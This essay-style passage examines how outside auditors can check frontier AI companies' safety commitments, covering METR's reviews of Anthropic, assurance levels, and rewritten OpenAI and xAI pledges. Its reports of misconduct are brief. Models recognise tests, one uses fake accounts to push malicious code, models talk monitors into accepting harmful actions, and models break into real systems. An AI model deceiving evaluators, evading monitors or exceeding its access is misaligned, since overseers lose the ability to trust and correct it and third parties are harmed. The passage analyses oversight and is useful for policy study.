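Volkswagen's software could recognise the emissions test because the test was always the same. Regulators can avoid that in AI tests by keeping the questions secret, but a model normally runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can see every question as it arrives.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes running such tests in secure environments that the company cannot observe or influence. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have tried one system of this kind, in which special hardware hides the tester's questions from the company and the company's model from the tester. So far they have used it only with small models that aren't in commercial use.

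A model may recognise a test even when the company doesn't know about it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, while AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested. If the two organisations with the best view of the results can't tell, a secret test is not enough by itself. Testers also need records of what models do in ordinary use, much as regulators needed to measure cars on the road.

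### Who judges, and who can change the rules

People who would be worse off if a model crossed a threshold shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether it has. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. This was probably a mistake, but it favored Anthropic's conclusion, and one answer matters in a small survey. METR also objected to the survey's framing and its coarse answer options. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the original evidence alone, and agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

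But an outside assessor can still depend on the company for evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic did not pay for the work, which helps keep the assessment independent, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

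A company can also change a threshold just as a model reaches it, a weakness that rules for revising the commitment can address. California requires companies to explain a change within 30 days of making it, and Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section on what changed since the previous report, including the company's thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. These disclosures let critics object, but by then the new threshold already applies.

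A stricter rule would let a company tighten a commitment immediately but loosen it only for models whose training starts after the announcement. The company would also report results under both versions for the first model covered by the new wording. Under this rule, Anthropic's narrower security standard of May 2025 could not have applied to Claude Opus 4, which the company released eight days later. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or admit a breach. OpenAI would have complied easily, because it rated Astra under its existing definition before making any changes.

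The drawback is that a company would be stuck with its mistakes for longer. If three months was too short for careful testing, Anthropic would have had to keep rushing. An exception for changes that an outside reviewer considers harmless would help, provided the reviewer is quick. A company could still loosen a promise long before any model comes close to triggering it, when few people are paying attention.

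### Written arguments

Safety cases, which OpenAI proposed for frontier training runs in September 2026, suit dangers for which nobody has a good metric. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote something close to a safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations under Anthropic's policy. They concluded that the risk of catastrophe from their models acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible", and published the report with one review by colleagues and another by METR.

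The August 2026 Risk Report's section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) has the same form. It rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Each claim has its own evidence, so a critic can identify which one fails, which wouldn't be possible if the company only said that it takes safety seriously.

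The person writing a safety case may start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had treated the safety case as a formality because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. An AI company with a finished model and a launch date would be at least as tempted to assume its model is safe. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who looks for flaws in it and can see the underlying evidence.

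### Four levels of assurance

Several of these remedies depend on an outsider who can see private records. Brundage and more than forty co-authors, many of them from organisations that already evaluate AI companies, describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank how much confidence an outside audit can give. At higher levels, auditors need more access and rely less on trusting the company.

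| Level | What the auditors do | What they could catch | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks and mostly accept what the company tells them | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spend months gathering direct evidence, and check that the model they tested is the one in use | Sloppiness, selective reporting of good results, policies that staff ignore | Problems outside their samples, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
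| AAL-3 | Watch the whole company over several years, with full access | Most corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Verify activity through hardware and tamper-evident records, with several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

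Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, with heavy investment. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even the highest are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding enough auditors and getting companies to open their records are harder problems.

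Besides secret tests, they propose other measures against gaming. Auditors would choose their own metrics and methods instead of confirming that the company had passed the tests it selected. They would sample logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, and track computing power to find models the company hadn't disclosed. Employees would have protected ways to report concealment and could earn bounties for doing so. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would assume the worst, as financial auditors do when they can't get the evidence they need. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and findings would lapse when the system changed.

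AAL-2 includes a check that the tested model is the one in use. This would have caught the mismatch when Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on a leaderboard, but it would help less with other promises, such as those about computing power. Computing power is technically difficult to track, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take much of what companies say about it on trust. So although a promise about computing power looks simpler than one about a test score, it needs a deeper audit.

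Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and would more easily spot those who favor the companies. Her argument seems right for loss of control, but it is less persuasive for promises about staffing, test versions or deadlines, which an auditor could check today.

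### What METR found with private access

METR's October 2026 review helps test how much private access adds, because METR worked under fairly poor conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

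METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticised its argument, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. METR considered the benchmark a poor proxy, partly because it missed models that persuade the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since done this in real incidents. One incident also looked like a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on the whole argument for that claim.

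METR could have made most of these points from the public version. The private version added examples of worrying behaviour by earlier models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR raised its estimate of the risk that models would sabotage safety research in two ways, and lowered its opinion of the monitoring. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the passages it had withheld, attack its own monitoring system from end to end to find weaknesses, and add to its list of dangers that AI could corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

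The overall verdict stayed the same, but a reader of the public version would have trusted the safeguards too much. This case and the estimate of a near-twofold speed-up both concern one company, which volunteered for the scrutiny, but in both cases the public version was the more reassuring one.

Preparing material for an outsider can also reveal incidents that a company's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff then found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed, while they were assembling material METR had requested and before METR had read any of it. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

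Since then METR has received much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which according to 春夏冬 has six members, with company hardware and desks. Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to remove certain kinds of confidential information, and it decides what counts. METR can say publicly what access it had.

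A company's power to remove information from an outside assessment still matters a great deal. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, but the public has to take METR's judgment on trust, which Cotra had warned against six weeks earlier.

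Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The October review is some evidence that METR is not too friendly, since METR published harsh criticism while Anthropic still had a veto. The objection about access is harder to answer, because the bank supervisors Anthropic cites as its model work inside the largest banks by law, while METR needs Anthropic's permission.

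### OpenAI's pledge, rewritten

With these remedies, OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power might have read as follows:

> In every quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, OpenAI will give the Superalignment team, or a successor doing the same research, at least a fifth of the chip-hours that its working chips could supply in the second quarter of 2023. The team will decide how to use them. Work on the safety of current products does not count. Within 60 days of each quarter's end, an outside auditor will publish the hours delivered as a percentage of this minimum, and the change in computing power for OpenAI's other safety work. OpenAI may loosen these terms only with a year's notice.

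This version follows one of the more generous readings of the original, in which the team gets the same amount each year. A smaller promise would work as well if the text made its size clear. OpenAI couldn't wait until the final year to provide the chips, count chips it had only ordered, or count other teams' work toward the commitment after disbanding this one. The auditor would publish only percentages, so competitors wouldn't learn how many chips OpenAI had.

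The auditor's first figure would have covered July to September 2023, before the fight over Sam Altman's job as chief executive, and would have been due by 29 November, about a week after he returned. The public would have known whether the team was short of chips from the start or only after its leader lost that fight, which people familiar with the team still dispute. The audit might also be easier than most audits of computing power. OpenAI would have a reason to exaggerate the computing hours it provided, but the researchers who were supposed to receive them could contradict it.

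Other loopholes remain. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, the minimum would fall from 20 percent of that capacity in the first year to 0.7 percent in the fourth. OpenAI could deliver the hours in blocks too small for large experiments, or leave the team with plenty of chips and hardly any researchers. The team might work on problems that mostly help sell products, and executives could still refuse to hand over the chips.

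### xAI's limit on lying, rewritten

xAI's limit needs more changes to the conditions of the test than to the number:

> xAI will not offer a model in any setting unless an outside tester finds that it lies on fewer than half of 1,000 MASK-style questions that xAI has not seen. The tester will use the system prompt that customers get, and the entire 95 percent confidence interval for the model's lying rate must be below 50 percent. xAI will also publish how often the model answered honestly, evaded the question or agreed with a user's mistake. If the grading changes, xAI will publish the same model's results under both the old and new grading.

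Four of the six results xAI reported in 2025 were below one half. With the confidence interval and 1,000 questions, a model would have to score below about 46.9 percent to pass. Grok 4, at 43 percent, and Grok 4.1 without reasoning, at 46, would still have passed. Grok 4.1 with reasoning, at 49, would have failed, and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, at 47, would have been too close to call because xAI rounded the figure. The commitment's other terms would have prevented xAI from exempting its coding model or reporting only the reasoning setting. They would also have let outsiders tell in 2026 how much of the improvement came from the new grading.

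Training on the test questions would no longer help much, since the tester would write new ones. xAI could still train on similar questions, but that would be a benefit if it made the model lie less in general. Publishing the model's evasions would show whether it avoided lying by refusing to answer, but xAI could still release it.

A limit of one half is still lax, MASK would miss some lies, and xAI could drop the commitment before its next model. The rewritten limit would also reveal very little about loss of control. For that risk, xAI would do better to write a safety case, drawing on its simulated sabotage scenarios, and have an outside evaluator look for flaws in it. This would have to happen before xAI used the model internally, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released when they did so.
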